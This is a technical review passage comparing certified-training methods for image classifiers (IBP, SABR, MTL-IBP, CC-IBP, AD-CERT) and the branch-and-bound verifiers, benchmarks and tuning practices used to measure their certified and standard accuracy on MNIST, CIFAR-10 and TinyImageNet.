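### How much does expressivity explain?

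The main evidence for expressivity is that quite different formulas give similar results when tuned similarly. At 2/255, the CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR networks with the lowest sums are within 0.7 points of each other in standard accuracy and 0.4 points in certified accuracy.

On larger datasets, the settings also mattered far more than the loss formula. Retuned SABR came close to the averaged losses on TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 with exactly the settings used for CC-IBP, including the same value for λ as for α. Earlier work had doubled the width of the SABR network without retuning it this way. On TinyImageNet, that wider network reached only 28.97% standard and 21.36% certified accuracy, almost ten and more than four points below the retuned one.

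The new settings could still have worked because they made the estimate of the worst-case loss closer. Reducing λ from 0.4 to 0.01 also changes how close SABR's estimate is, and the branch-and-bound test covered only CIFAR-10.

Expressivity is also a weak explanation in theory. An expressive family includes both attack training and IBP training, so with the best α it should do at least as well as either. But the definition doesn't imply that a mixture will do better than both, or determine which α to use.

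The definition also restricts only the value of the loss, whereas training depends on its gradient. Consider this artificial loss:

the smaller of (IBP loss) and (attack loss + α/(1 − α)).

The mixed loss equals the attack loss at α = 0, rises continuously with α, and becomes the IBP loss as α approaches 1, so it is expressive. But suppose an image has an attack loss of 1 and an IBP loss of 1,000. At α = 0.5, the mixed loss is 2. This is the attack loss plus a constant, so it has the same gradient as the attack loss. Training would do nothing to tighten the bound for this image, so an expressive loss can still be a poor one.

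### Later evidence

A similar problem arises with real losses. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) compares two expressive losses, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in a training setup without the usual precautions against large interval bounds. The researchers tuned both losses to maximise the share of images that IBP could certify. IBP certified almost 20% of images for the network trained with Exp-IBP and practically none for the one trained with MTL-IBP.

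The difference comes from how the two losses respond to very large bounds. The table shows their values for an image with an attack loss of 1.

| IBP loss | MTL-IBP, α = 0.000001 | MTL-IBP, α = 0.01 | Exp-IBP, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00001 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 10.99 | 2.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 10,001 | 3.98 |

With a tiny α, the MTL-IBP loss barely changes once the IBP loss falls to 1,000, so training does little to reduce the IBP loss further. With a larger α, the MTL-IBP loss explodes when the bounds are loose, which makes training unstable. Exp-IBP avoids both problems. On a shallower network with much smaller bounds, MTL-IBP could be tuned to behave much like Exp-IBP. The researchers believe this is why the two perform so similarly in ordinary certified training, where special initialization and penalties keep the bounds small. The formula of the loss may therefore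 seem unimportant only because the rest of the training procedure makes the two losses behave alike.

Later comparisons of SABR and MTL-IBP at first appeared to conflict with De Palma and colleagues' retuning. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues also tuned both methods systematically, but on TinyImageNet SABR reached only 30.58% standard and 20.96% certified accuracy, compared with 35.97% and 27.73% for MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues then searched a broader range of settings automatically and found that SABR could match MTL-IBP closely on this dataset. SABR did better where standard accuracy was high and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high, so the two formulas aren't interchangeable, but the results support the view that they can perform about equally well.

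Strict expressivity doesn't seem to be necessary either. AD-CERT doesn't meet the definition, yet it matches or slightly exceeds MTL-IBP in certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found that at 8/255, even IBP training mixed with the clean loss, which isn't expressive either, produced some of the best available trade-offs. All these methods have an adjustable weight on the interval bounds, so a looser version of the hypothesis, that a tunable weight is what matters, could still be true.

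Both explanations remain in use. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which introduced AD-CERT, attributes the success of SABR and TAPS to smaller approximation errors, but that of MTL-IBP to fine control through α.

The error of the estimate and the strength of the regularization are hard to separate because a smaller λ or α usually changes both. CTBENCH measured regularization strength through propagation tightness, which is high when training has forced a network into a form that suits interval arithmetic. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ranking by certified accuracy was the exact reverse of the ranking by tightness. At the larger radii there was no clear relationship, and networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy. Either explanation can account for the result at the smaller radii, since weaker regularization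 should help there under both. A more decisive experiment would compare losses that regularize a network equally strongly but differ in how closely they estimate its worst-case loss.

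## What does it take to prove these networks robust after training?

Training a network with a mixed loss does not prove it robust, and interval bounds are often too loose to prove it afterward. The strongest verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into cases that are easier to bound.

### Branch and bound

For one image and one rival class, the method works as follows.

1. Compute an upper bound on Δ, enclosing each unstable ReLU between straight lines. If the bound is below 0, the proof is complete.
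2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample, an input in the box where Δ is 0 or more. If one turns up, the network is not robust and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem into two cases. In one the neuron is on and passes its input through unchanged, and in the other it is off and outputs 0.
4. Treat each case in the same way, until the verifier has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

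Splitting a neuron helps because it is exactly linear in each of the two cases, so its enclosing lines no longer add any error. Once a case fixes every ReLU, a linear program finds the exact maximum. Given unlimited time, branch and bound therefore proves or disproves robustness for every image.

The number of cases can double with each additional unstable neuron. CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10. If the average shares of unstable ReLUs that Müller and colleagues measured at a radius of 2/255 held in every layer, about 2,700 would be unstable after IBP training, 8,400 after SABR training and 150,000 after PGD training. No computer could work through 2^2,700 cases, so the method is practical only when good bounds settle most cases after a few splits.

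### Proving the two-input network robust

The two-input network has two unstable ReLUs and therefore four cases.

| h1 | h2 | Δ | Largest Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.5·x2 − 1 | −0.5 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 − 1 | −0.5 |
| off | on | −(x1 + 0.5·x2) − 1 | −1 |
| off | off | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, h2 is off, so x1 + 0.5·x2 is at most 0. Then x1 + x2 is at most 0.5·x2, which is at most 0.5. Since Δ is at most −0.5 in every case, the network is robust at (0, 0).

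A verifier can finish with only two cases if it splits the right neuron. Before any split, it can use h1 ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1 and h2 ≥ a·(x1 + 0.5·x2), where any slope a from 0 to 1 is valid. The upper limit on Δ is then |0.5 − a| + 0.5·(1 − a). CROWN's fixed rule sets a = 0 here, which gives a limit of 1. α-CROWN, a refinement, adjusts the slopes by gradient steps and can reach a = 0.5. This lowers the limit to 0.25, the same as DeepZ's, which still doesn't prove robustness.

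Now suppose the verifier splits h1. If h1 is off, Δ is −h2 − 1, which is at most −1 because h2 is never negative. If h1 is on, it equals x1 + x2 exactly, and choosing a = 1 for h2 gives Δ ≤ 0.5·x2 − 1, which is at most −0.5. This proves both cases without splitting h2.

Splitting h2 first works less well. If h2 is off, Δ is at most 0.5·(x1 + x2), which reaches 1 at the corner (1, 1). But h2 is off only where x1 + 0.5·x2 ≤ 0, which excludes that corner. A method called β-CROWN uses this condition to tighten the bound. It subtracts β·(x1 + 0.5·x2), which cannot lower the expression in this case, and looks for the best β ≥ 0. With β = 0.5, only 0.25·x2 remains, so the bound falls to 0.25. The bound is also 0.25 when h2 is on. The verifier then has to split h1 in both cases, giving four cases in total.

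This assumes that the verifier keeps the original input range of h1 after the split. De Palma and colleagues do keep the original ranges, which they compute only once per image. Their rule for choosing a neuron to split is based partly on the area between its enclosing lines, the same area that COLT's penalty reduces. This area is larger for h1, which favours the better split.

### MN-BaB, OVAL and α,β-CROWN

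Three verifiers produced most of the certified accuracies for mixed losses. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues introduced MN-BaB in 2022, and it was used to certify the SABR and TAPS networks. MN stands for multi-neuron, because the verifier can bound several ReLUs jointly. Müller and colleagues explain that it replaces the boxes of interval arithmetic with polyhedra, which capture linear layers exactly and ReLU layers much more precisely, and that it splits the problem into subproblems if the bounds are still too loose.

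De Palma and colleagues used the OVAL framework to certify their networks trained with averaged losses. They first tried IBP and CROWN, which take little time. If both failed, they used α-CROWN to tighten the ranges of the unstable neurons in five steps, then ran branch and bound, using β-CROWN to bound the output in each subproblem. To find counterexamples, they tested the inputs at which the linear bounds peaked and started a 500-step attack from some of them. They allowed 1,800 seconds per image, but on most datasets the verifier stopped sooner if its estimated running time exceeded the limit.

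The verifier α,β-CROWN also combines these two bounding methods. Kaulen and colleagues used it for their 2026 comparison, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They kept its standard settings because tuning the verifier might have favoured one training method over another.

### Weaker regularization needs a stronger verifier

Müller and colleagues tested how much SABR's certified accuracy depends on the verifier. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with subselection ratios λ from 0.0125 to 1 and certified each on the first 1,000 test images with IBP, DeepPoly and MN-BaB. At λ = 1, which is IBP training, the choice of verifier made little difference. As λ fell, standard and adversarial accuracy rose, but the certified accuracies from the three verifiers diverged.

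As λ shrank, certified accuracy dropped quickly with IBP as the verifier, even though SABR uses interval bounds in training. With DeepPoly it dropped more slowly, but the networks' higher accuracy did not raise it. It rose at first only with MN-BaB, then fell once λ was too small. The pattern was the same at both radii and stronger in a narrower network. Müller and colleagues suggest that the added accuracy may rely on interactions between neurons that only MN-BaB captures.

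Certification also takes longer as the regularization weakens. Mao and colleagues measured this for TAPS on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, with one ReLU layer attacked. In the table, w is the weight on the TAPS gradient relative to the IBP gradient, and the time is the average per image.

| Training | Time | Standard | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss only | 2.3 s | 97.6% | 93.37% | 93.15% |
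| w = 1 | 4.5 s | 97.86% | 93.80% | 93.36% |
| w = 5 | 6.9 s | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% |
| w = 10 | 15.7 s | 98.25% | 94.43% | 93.02% |
| w = 15 * | 42.8 s | 98.53% | 95.00% | 91.55% |
| w = 20 * | 73.7 s | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% |
| TAPS gradient only * | 569.7 s | 98.0% | 94.00% | 45.00% |
| TAPS loss only * | 817.1 s | 98.5% | 94.50% | 17.50% |

\* The verifier covered only part of the test set within two days.

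Adversarial accuracy barely changes, but the share of images that the verifier leaves undecided grows from 0.2% to 77%. The attacks may have missed real errors on some of these images, but the long running times suggest that many are too hard for the verifier to prove robust.

The starred rows are less precise than the others. If the verifier handles images one at a time, at 817 seconds each, it can finish only about 210 in two days. With so few images, chance could shift the result by several points, but it can't explain a fall from over 93% to 17.5%.

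Adversarial training has no interval term. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues trained ten networks this way, including the PGD network without certificates on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They used PGD and EDAC, another adversarial method, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at two radii each and on TinyImageNet at one. With the same limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier certified none of the first ten test images for any of these networks. Its failure is clearest on MNIST at 0.1, where the PGD network misclassified only about 1% of all test images under attack, including those it got wrong without one, so proofs probably existed for most of the ten images.

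Ten images are a small sample, so the "approximately zero" reported for any single network is a rough estimate. If the verifier could certify a quarter of all test images for some network, it would still fail on all of the first ten about one time in 18. All ten networks gave the same result, so such a high share is unlikely in general.

### How far quick bounds go

Some of the progress made with mixed losses does not depend on branch and bound. De Palma and colleagues certified their networks with three levels of effort. The table gives the certified accuracy of the MTL-IBP networks.

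| Dataset and radius | IBP only | IBP and CROWN | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.67% | 97.17% | 98.38% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.45% | 92.45% | 93.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.11% | 23.65% | 26.09% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 1.41% | 10.87% | 12.13% |

On TinyImageNet and ImageNet64, IBP and CROWN together find about nine-tenths of the certificates. That is enough to beat STAPS on TinyImageNet and the best earlier published result on ImageNet64, SortNet's 9.54%. The same is true of CC-IBP and Exp-IBP. So a stronger verifier can't be the main reason for the improvement on these two datasets. The quick verifier must include CROWN, though, because IBP alone certifies almost nothing there.

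On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, by contrast, branch and bound adds almost 12 points to the MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy. Without it, quick bounds certify 51.35%, slightly less than the 52.85% that interval bounds alone had certified for Shi and colleagues' IBP network. The MTL-IBP network then leads only in standard accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues found the same reversal when they retrained networks with published settings in a single codebase and certified them with CROWN. At 2/255, certified accuracy was 53.21% for IBP training, 50.09% for MTL-IBP and 46.29% for SABR. IBP had the lowest adversarial accuracy, at 57.50%, compared with 68.76% for MTL-IBP and 64.06% for SABR. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MTL-IBP and SABR, whose developers chose α and λ for use with a complete verifier.

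### Time limits and total cost

Certifying a network can take much longer than training it. Müller and colleagues needed about 28 hours on one GPU to certify a SABR network on CIFAR-10, four times as long as training it took. On MNIST, training took about three hours and certification about 34. On TinyImageNet, however, training took more than two days and certification only two hours.

The imbalance was greater in the 2026 comparison by Kaulen and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their search for good MTL-IBP settings took 237 hours on an H100 GPU. It covered 300 trials at less than an hour each, including a check of each network with quick bounds. Complete verification of ten selected networks took 1,311 hours, or more than five days per network. Verification took an average of 47 seconds per image for networks trained with MTL-IBP, 52 for SABR and 7 for IBP.

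Someone who wanted a certificate for every new image in use would have to pay this cost each time.

Kaulen and colleagues also examined the effect of a shorter time limit. They compared training methods by their Pareto fronts, where a method's front consists of the networks that no other network trained with that method beats on both standard and certified accuracy. Cutting the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds left most of the same networks on the fronts. On TinyImageNet, keeping most of the same networks required a limit of 250 seconds.

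| Dataset and radius | Method | Shorter limit | Total time at 1,000 s | Total time at shorter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 100 s | 1,311 hours | 208 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 100 s | 1,585 hours | 227 hours |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 250 s | 208 hours | 119 hours |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 250 s | 888 hours | 445 hours |

On CIFAR-10, these figures show a six- to sevenfold reduction, although the paper describes it as more than tenfold. The total time doesn't fall in proportion to the limit because images that the verifier settles quickly take as long as before.

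For the MTL-IBP networks, the shorter limit can also lower certified accuracy by at most about 7.5 percentage points. With a limit of 100 seconds, verification took about 7.5 seconds per image on average, so no more than about 7.5% of the test images could have reached the limit. Only those images could gain certificates from a limit ten times as long. Kaulen and colleagues found that longer limits raised certified accuracy, usually without changing the shape of the fronts much. They still recommend long limits for final published results.

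They call on researchers to train networks that take little compute to verify, instead of continually raising time limits to gain a few more certificates. They worry mainly that the current practice could restrict the field to groups with large computing clusters.

The experiment with time limits supports part of this proposal. It shows that 100 seconds of branch and bound are usually enough to tell good settings from bad ones, but it does not show that quick bounds alone would be enough. Kaulen and colleagues tested quick bounds separately, by ranking the networks selected for each method by their certified accuracy under CROWN and again under complete verification. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. At 2/255, the correlation was only 0.33. The ten networks compared at 2/255 had already done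 well under quick bounds, which makes them harder to rank, but a researcher who relied on CROWN alone could still easily miss the best of them.

### Errors in the verifiers

Every certificate depends on the verifier's code being correct. Ordinary benchmarks can't test this well, because nobody knows the right answer for the hard cases. If a verifier reports that an image is robust and no other tool finds a counterexample, the benchmark can't show whether the proof is valid.

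*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests whether verifiers' proofs can be trusted, using networks that contain 206 deliberately planted counterexamples. A verifier that claims a proof for one of these cases must be wrong. Most verifiers run an attack first and stop if it finds a counterexample, so the researchers designed the planted ones to evade attacks and force the verifier to attempt a proof. The tests exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

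The developers of α,β-CROWN then proposed a version of the benchmark for an annual contest between verifiers, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The benchmark's networks use only standard components such as linear layers, convolutions and ReLUs, which also make up most of CNN7, so the bugs can arise in ordinary architectures.

These bugs don't mean that any published certified accuracy is wrong. Researchers can catch some false certificates by attacking the certified images, since a successful attack would refute the proof. But the planted counterexamples show that such attacks can miss an error, so failed attacks are only weak evidence that a verifier is correct. Rounding errors, which Szász and colleagues studied, can also lead to false certificates, even when the code does what its developers intended.

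Such errors are more likely to affect results for mixed losses than results for IBP training. Verifying an IBP-trained network rarely takes more than interval arithmetic, whose two rules are easy to check. Every certificate for the MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 comes from CROWN or branch and bound, which need far more complicated code.

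## How large is the advantage when every method is tuned equally well?

Certifying a single network can take days, so most papers on certified training copy older methods' results from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods. Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to replace such comparisons. They point out that the copied results often come from different verifiers and time limits, and they say that researchers tend to tune a method only until it beats the published baselines, which stay at their old settings.

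For plain IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, later papers usually quote a certified accuracy of 52.85%, which Shi and colleagues measured with interval bounds alone. When Mao and colleagues retrained the same architecture with better settings, interval bounds certified 54.22% of the test images and the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB certified 55.99%. The quoted figure was about three points too low, and the change of verifier accounts for a little over half of that gap.

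Switching between two strong verifiers matters far less. At the same radius, MN-BaB and OVAL both certified 6,436 of the 10,000 test images for one network, and only 15 images received a certificate from just one of them.

Differences in network width also distort the tables, as in the comparison of the averaged losses with a double-width SABR network. Luck distorts them too, because earlier papers, according to Mao and colleagues, trained with three random seeds and reported only the best run.

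### One code base for every method

CTBENCH trains every method on CNN7 with the same software. It first tries quickly computed bounds, then passes the remaining images to MN-BaB, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

While writing CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues found two faults in how earlier programs handled batch normalization. When a batch doesn't fit into memory, a program can process it in parts and add up the gradients. Earlier code normalized each part with its own statistics, so the larger batch did not make the statistics more reliable. Earlier code also changed statistics within a single training step, using long-run averages for the attack and the robust loss but the current batch for the clean loss. The two losses were therefore computed on slightly different networks, which interfered with training on a mixture of them. CTBENCH sets the statistics once per batch. This allowed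 the clean loss to have up to 30% of the weight, which could greatly improve standard and certified accuracy at small radii.

Mao and colleagues then searched a grid of settings for each method. Networks trained with published settings often overfitted, so the researchers strengthened the penalty on the weights until accuracy was roughly the same on the training and validation images. They tuned for certified accuracy and treated any gain in standard accuracy as a bonus.

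They say the effects of the new code and the new settings can't be fully separated. For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, the published settings gave 93.18% certified accuracy in CTBENCH, almost the same as the published 93.10%, and tuning raised it to 93.80%. The code seems to matter more elsewhere. With a smaller, five-layer network and identical settings, IBP training reached 92.88% in CTBENCH but only 81.81% in De Palma and colleagues' code, though the settings were tuned in CTBENCH and may have suited it better.

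The table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in CTBENCH.

| Dataset and radius | IBP | SABR | STAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49% / 55.99% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 77.05% / 64.21% | 78.82% / 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51% / 35.28% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 51.49% / 35.11% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77% / 19.82% | 30.58% / 20.96% | 30.63% / 22.31% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

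At 2/255, all three mixed losses still beat IBP by at least 7.6 points of certified accuracy and 9.5 points of standard accuracy. The order among the three is much less certain, because their certified accuracies over three runs averaged between 63.62% and 64.00%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points. At 8/255, the four methods differ by only 0.3 points in certified accuracy, though MTL-IBP leads IBP by almost six points in standard accuracy.

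On MNIST at 0.3, the advantage of mixed-loss methods over IBP shrank by more than two-thirds in CTBENCH. In the published figures, IBP left 6.90% of the test images without a certificate and the best mixed-loss methods left 6.38%, so IBP's error was 8.15% larger. In CTBENCH, the errors were 6.20% for IBP and 6.05% for TAPS, so IBP's was 2.48% larger. Even this difference may be chance, since the averages over three runs differ by 0.08 points, with standard deviations of about 0.1. Compared with MTL-IBP, IBP's error went from 28% larger to 24% larger on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and stayed about 11% larger on TinyImageNet.

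The methods also tend to succeed on the same images. Mao and colleagues trained six networks with certified methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. MN-BaB certified 4,311 test images for all six networks and failed to certify 2,350 for any of them. If the networks failed independently, the expected numbers would be 507 and 35. Some images seem to be hard for every current method, however well it is tuned.

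Mao and colleagues tuned MTL-IBP more thoroughly than SABR in CTBENCH. They tried three values of MTL-IBP's α on each task. For SABR, they mostly kept the published subselection ratio λ, raising it if the network proved hard to certify but not trying smaller values. They therefore used λ = 0.4 on TinyImageNet, although De Palma and colleagues had already obtained much better results there with λ = 0.01. This choice probably explains much of MTL-IBP's lead over SABR on that dataset.

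When each method is represented by only one network, the result of a comparison between methods can also depend on which network is picked. At 2/255, for example, the MTL-IBP network in CTBENCH has 1.2 points more certified accuracy but 1.3 points less standard accuracy than the one De Palma and colleagues published.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared each method's whole Pareto front. A network is on its method's front if no other network trained with that method dominates it, meaning that no other is at least as good on both standard and certified accuracy and better on at least one. Neither of the two MTL-IBP networks above dominates the other, so both could be on the same front.

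To find the fronts, Kaulen and colleagues used an optimizer to tune all the main settings together, 14 for SABR and MTL-IBP and 12 for IBP. After ten random trials, the optimizer fits a statistical model that predicts each accuracy from the settings and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. It then trains a network with the settings expected to increase the area under the front the most, updates the model and repeats. They ran the optimizer three independent times per method on each benchmark, with 100 trials per run. The optimizer scored networks using quickly computed bounds, and only a selection of networks from the resulting fronts went through complete verification.

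The researchers also excluded networks of little practical interest. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for example, they required at least 60% standard accuracy and 40% certified accuracy. Without such limits, a search could waste its trials on what amounts to adversarial training.

The table shows the networks at the two ends of each front and one from the middle, listing standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second. The TinyImageNet front for MTL-IBP has only two networks.

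| Benchmark | Method | Highest standard | Middle | Highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 83.10% / 60.03% | 81.96% / 64.11% | 79.90% / 64.49% |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54% / 62.82% | 79.87% / 64.54% | 79.10% / 64.61% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49% / 54.13% | 77.69% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| | IBP | 75.26% / 54.29% | 71.40% / 55.54% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 59.12% / 28.68% | 58.12% / 31.55% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
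| | MTL-IBP | 58.82% / 32.55% | 55.03% / 34.72% | 51.87% / 35.74% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43% / 28.72% | 55.11% / 33.77% | 49.73% / 34.78% |
| | IBP | 62.20% / 28.33% | 56.87% / 32.83% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 42.27% / 23.13% | 42.10% / 27.42% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80% / 30.45% | none | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38% / 20.71% | 31.21% / 20.96% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
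| | IBP | 34.24% / 20.79% | 32.12% / 21.60% | 31.92% / 21.82% |

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that, at the two smaller radii, SABR is the better choice for high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is indeed 1.8 points above SABR's, but on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 its lead is only 0.12 points. When the researchers retrained each method with three seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, and they treat smaller differences from earlier results as insignificant. By that standard, the two methods tie in certified accuracy at 2/255, while SABR is clearly ahead in standard accuracy. Its middle network has 2.1 points more standard accuracy than MTL-IBP's and only 0.4 points less certified accuracy.

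At 8/255, all four methods have networks on the combined front. Those with the highest standard accuracy come from IBP and CROWN-IBP, and those with higher certified accuracy come from SABR and MTL-IBP, but the differences are modest.

### How much of the lead over IBP remains?

The next table gives the difference in certified accuracy between MTL-IBP and IBP, in percentage points. The published column compares the MTL-IBP results of De Palma and colleagues with the IBP results of Shi and colleagues. The last column uses the network with the highest certified accuracy on each front.

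| Dataset and radius | Published | CTBENCH | Pareto fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

At small radii, most of the lead remains, and on TinyImageNet the broader search widened it slightly. Both methods had been undertuned on that dataset, and MTL-IBP gained almost three points of certified accuracy over its CTBENCH result, while IBP gained two.

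Tuning narrows the gap more for CROWN-IBP, the other older method. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its published certified accuracy was 53.97%, and CTBENCH raised this to 57.11%. In the search by Kaulen and colleagues it reached 60.94%, with almost nine points more standard accuracy than in CTBENCH. MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy has therefore fallen from more than nine points to under four.

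The improved baseline is also a mixed loss, but it combines guaranteed bounds with the loss on the original image instead of the loss on an attack. The search could give weight to this clean loss, as Gowal and colleagues had done in 2018 but Shi and colleagues and CTBENCH did not for these two methods. In the CROWN-IBP network with 60.94% certified accuracy, the clean loss still had more than 60% of the weight at the end of training. The improved results therefore do not mean that training on guaranteed bounds alone has nearly caught up with mixed losses.

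On MNIST at 0.3, the advantage disappears. IBP reached 98.52% standard accuracy and 94.00% certified accuracy in this search, and the certified figure is higher than those Kaulen and colleagues list for SABR and MTL-IBP. They suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit on this benchmark and advise caution about any claimed improvement there.

### The settings that matter most

Kaulen and colleagues found that λ was as important for SABR as α was for MTL-IBP, and that λ had a large influence on every benchmark. The number of attack steps, the attack radius and the training radius also mattered. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the weight on the clean loss was among the most influential settings throughout.

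The best hyperparameter values are often far from the usual ones. At 2/255, the SABR network with the highest certified accuracy trained at about 1.5 times the target radius and ran its attack at about 2.9 times that radius. The best MTL-IBP networks began with four or five passes through the data on the clean loss alone, whereas earlier work had used at most one. On TinyImageNet, the biggest changes to MTL-IBP were larger radii and a much smaller α, about 0.001.

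In one test, Kaulen and colleagues varied only α, over 20 values, and kept De Palma and colleagues' other MTL-IBP settings. Judged by quick bounds, the full search gave fronts similar to those from varying α alone at 8/255 and partly better ones at 2/255. Adjusting α alone therefore recovers much of the front from a good starting point, but De Palma and colleagues needed a good deal of manual tuning to find that starting point.

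The search had limits that may have lowered some methods' results. It only tried λ and α between 0.001 and 0.5. On TinyImageNet, the best values lie at or near the lower limit, so smaller ones might do better. At 8/255, Müller and colleagues and CTBENCH both used λ = 0.7 for SABR, which is outside this range. The SABR network with the highest certified accuracy on that front used λ = 0.5, the largest value allowed, and its 34.96% is slightly below the 35.34% in CTBENCH. The researchers also trained on batches of 512 images instead of the usual 128 to make better use of their GPUs, although larger batches had lowered accuracy in their preliminary tests.

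### Tuning on the test images

All the accuracies above have the same flaw as the averaged losses, because the researchers chose the settings using the same images on which they report results. De Palma did the same for CC-Dist, to keep the comparison with earlier work fair. Some of the settings will have done well partly because they happened to suit those images.

To measure the effect on CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training images, repeated the search using only those images to choose the settings, and evaluated the selected networks on the test set. At 2/255, the original front dominated the new one for every method, and at 8/255 it did so almost everywhere. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these networks perform on new images. If the networks in the repeated search trained on only four-fifths of the data, that would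 account for part of the drop.

Tuning on the test set probably distorts the absolute accuracies in this study more than the comparison between methods, because every method had the same number of trials. In the older literature, the newest method usually had the most tuning, so test-set tuning would have favoured it.

Luck in training has a similar effect. The search trained each network only once, so a lucky run could put mediocre settings on the front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with three seeds, some settings dominated others in their average results.

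### The best published results

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, from June 2026, reports that AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy among ReLU networks on every benchmark it covers. But it compares AD-CERT mostly with single networks from CTBENCH, not with the Pareto fronts. The table combines the results from CTBENCH, the fronts and the two teacher-based methods. Each entry gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six runs.

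| Dataset and radius | Highest certified accuracy | Alternative with higher standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT: 99.25% / 98.53% | none |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP: 98.52% / 94.00% | AD-CERT: 98.85% / 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT: 79.21% / 65.08% | CC-Dist: 81.59% / 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT: 53.69% / 35.84% | CC-Dist: 55.18% / 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP: 39.75% / 30.67% | CC-Dist: 43.86% / 27.61% |
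| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist: 28.62% / 14.12% | none |

These are the best figures for ReLU networks. At 8/255, SortNet's 40.39% certified accuracy is still well ahead of all of them.

The teacher-based methods go beyond the fronts in some places, but rarely by much. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT certifies about half a point more than any network on the fronts. CC-Dist is almost level with SABR's middle network, which has 0.4 points more standard accuracy and 0.3 points less certified accuracy. Careful tuning thus let SABR roughly match CC-Dist without a teacher. The comparison somewhat favours SABR, because its figures come from a single run picked out of 300 trials.

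At 8/255, AD-CERT has about the same certified accuracy as the best MTL-IBP network, but its standard accuracy is 1.8 points higher. CC-Dist is ahead of MTL-IBP's middle network by less than half a point on both measures.

Results are most mixed on TinyImageNet. CC-Dist has the highest standard accuracy in the table and beats SABR's middle network on both standard and certified accuracy. AD-CERT, however, falls behind methods that use no teacher. It reaches 40.06% standard and 28.19% certified accuracy, while one SABR network reaches 40.61% and 28.86%. MTL-IBP has nearly the same standard accuracy as AD-CERT, but its certified accuracy is 2.5 points higher.

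None of these papers combines a teacher with the broader search. De Palma added a teacher to SABR on TinyImageNet, but the baseline had 41.13% standard and 26.46% certified accuracy, well short of the front. A teacher might still help a fully tuned network, or tuning might already provide most of the same gain.

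## Why does the advantage shrink for larger perturbations?

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, every well-tuned method built on interval bounds certifies about 35% of the test images, whether or not it also uses an attack. The mixed losses mainly improve standard accuracy over plain IBP, and retuning plain IBP removes much of that advantage.

In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP's standard accuracy averaged five points higher than IBP's, with almost the same certified accuracy. After the broader search by Kaulen and colleagues, one IBP network reached 52.59% standard and 35.09% certified accuracy, and one MTL-IBP network reached 54.18% and 35.27%. These two networks had nearly equal certified accuracy and differed by only 1.6 points in standard accuracy.

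### How much is there to gain?

A radius of 8/255 is harder for any network, so the advantage may shrink partly because there is less to gain. The adversarial accuracy of EDAC, the better of the two attack-based methods in CTBENCH, gives a rough idea of how many images a CNN7 network could be robust on.

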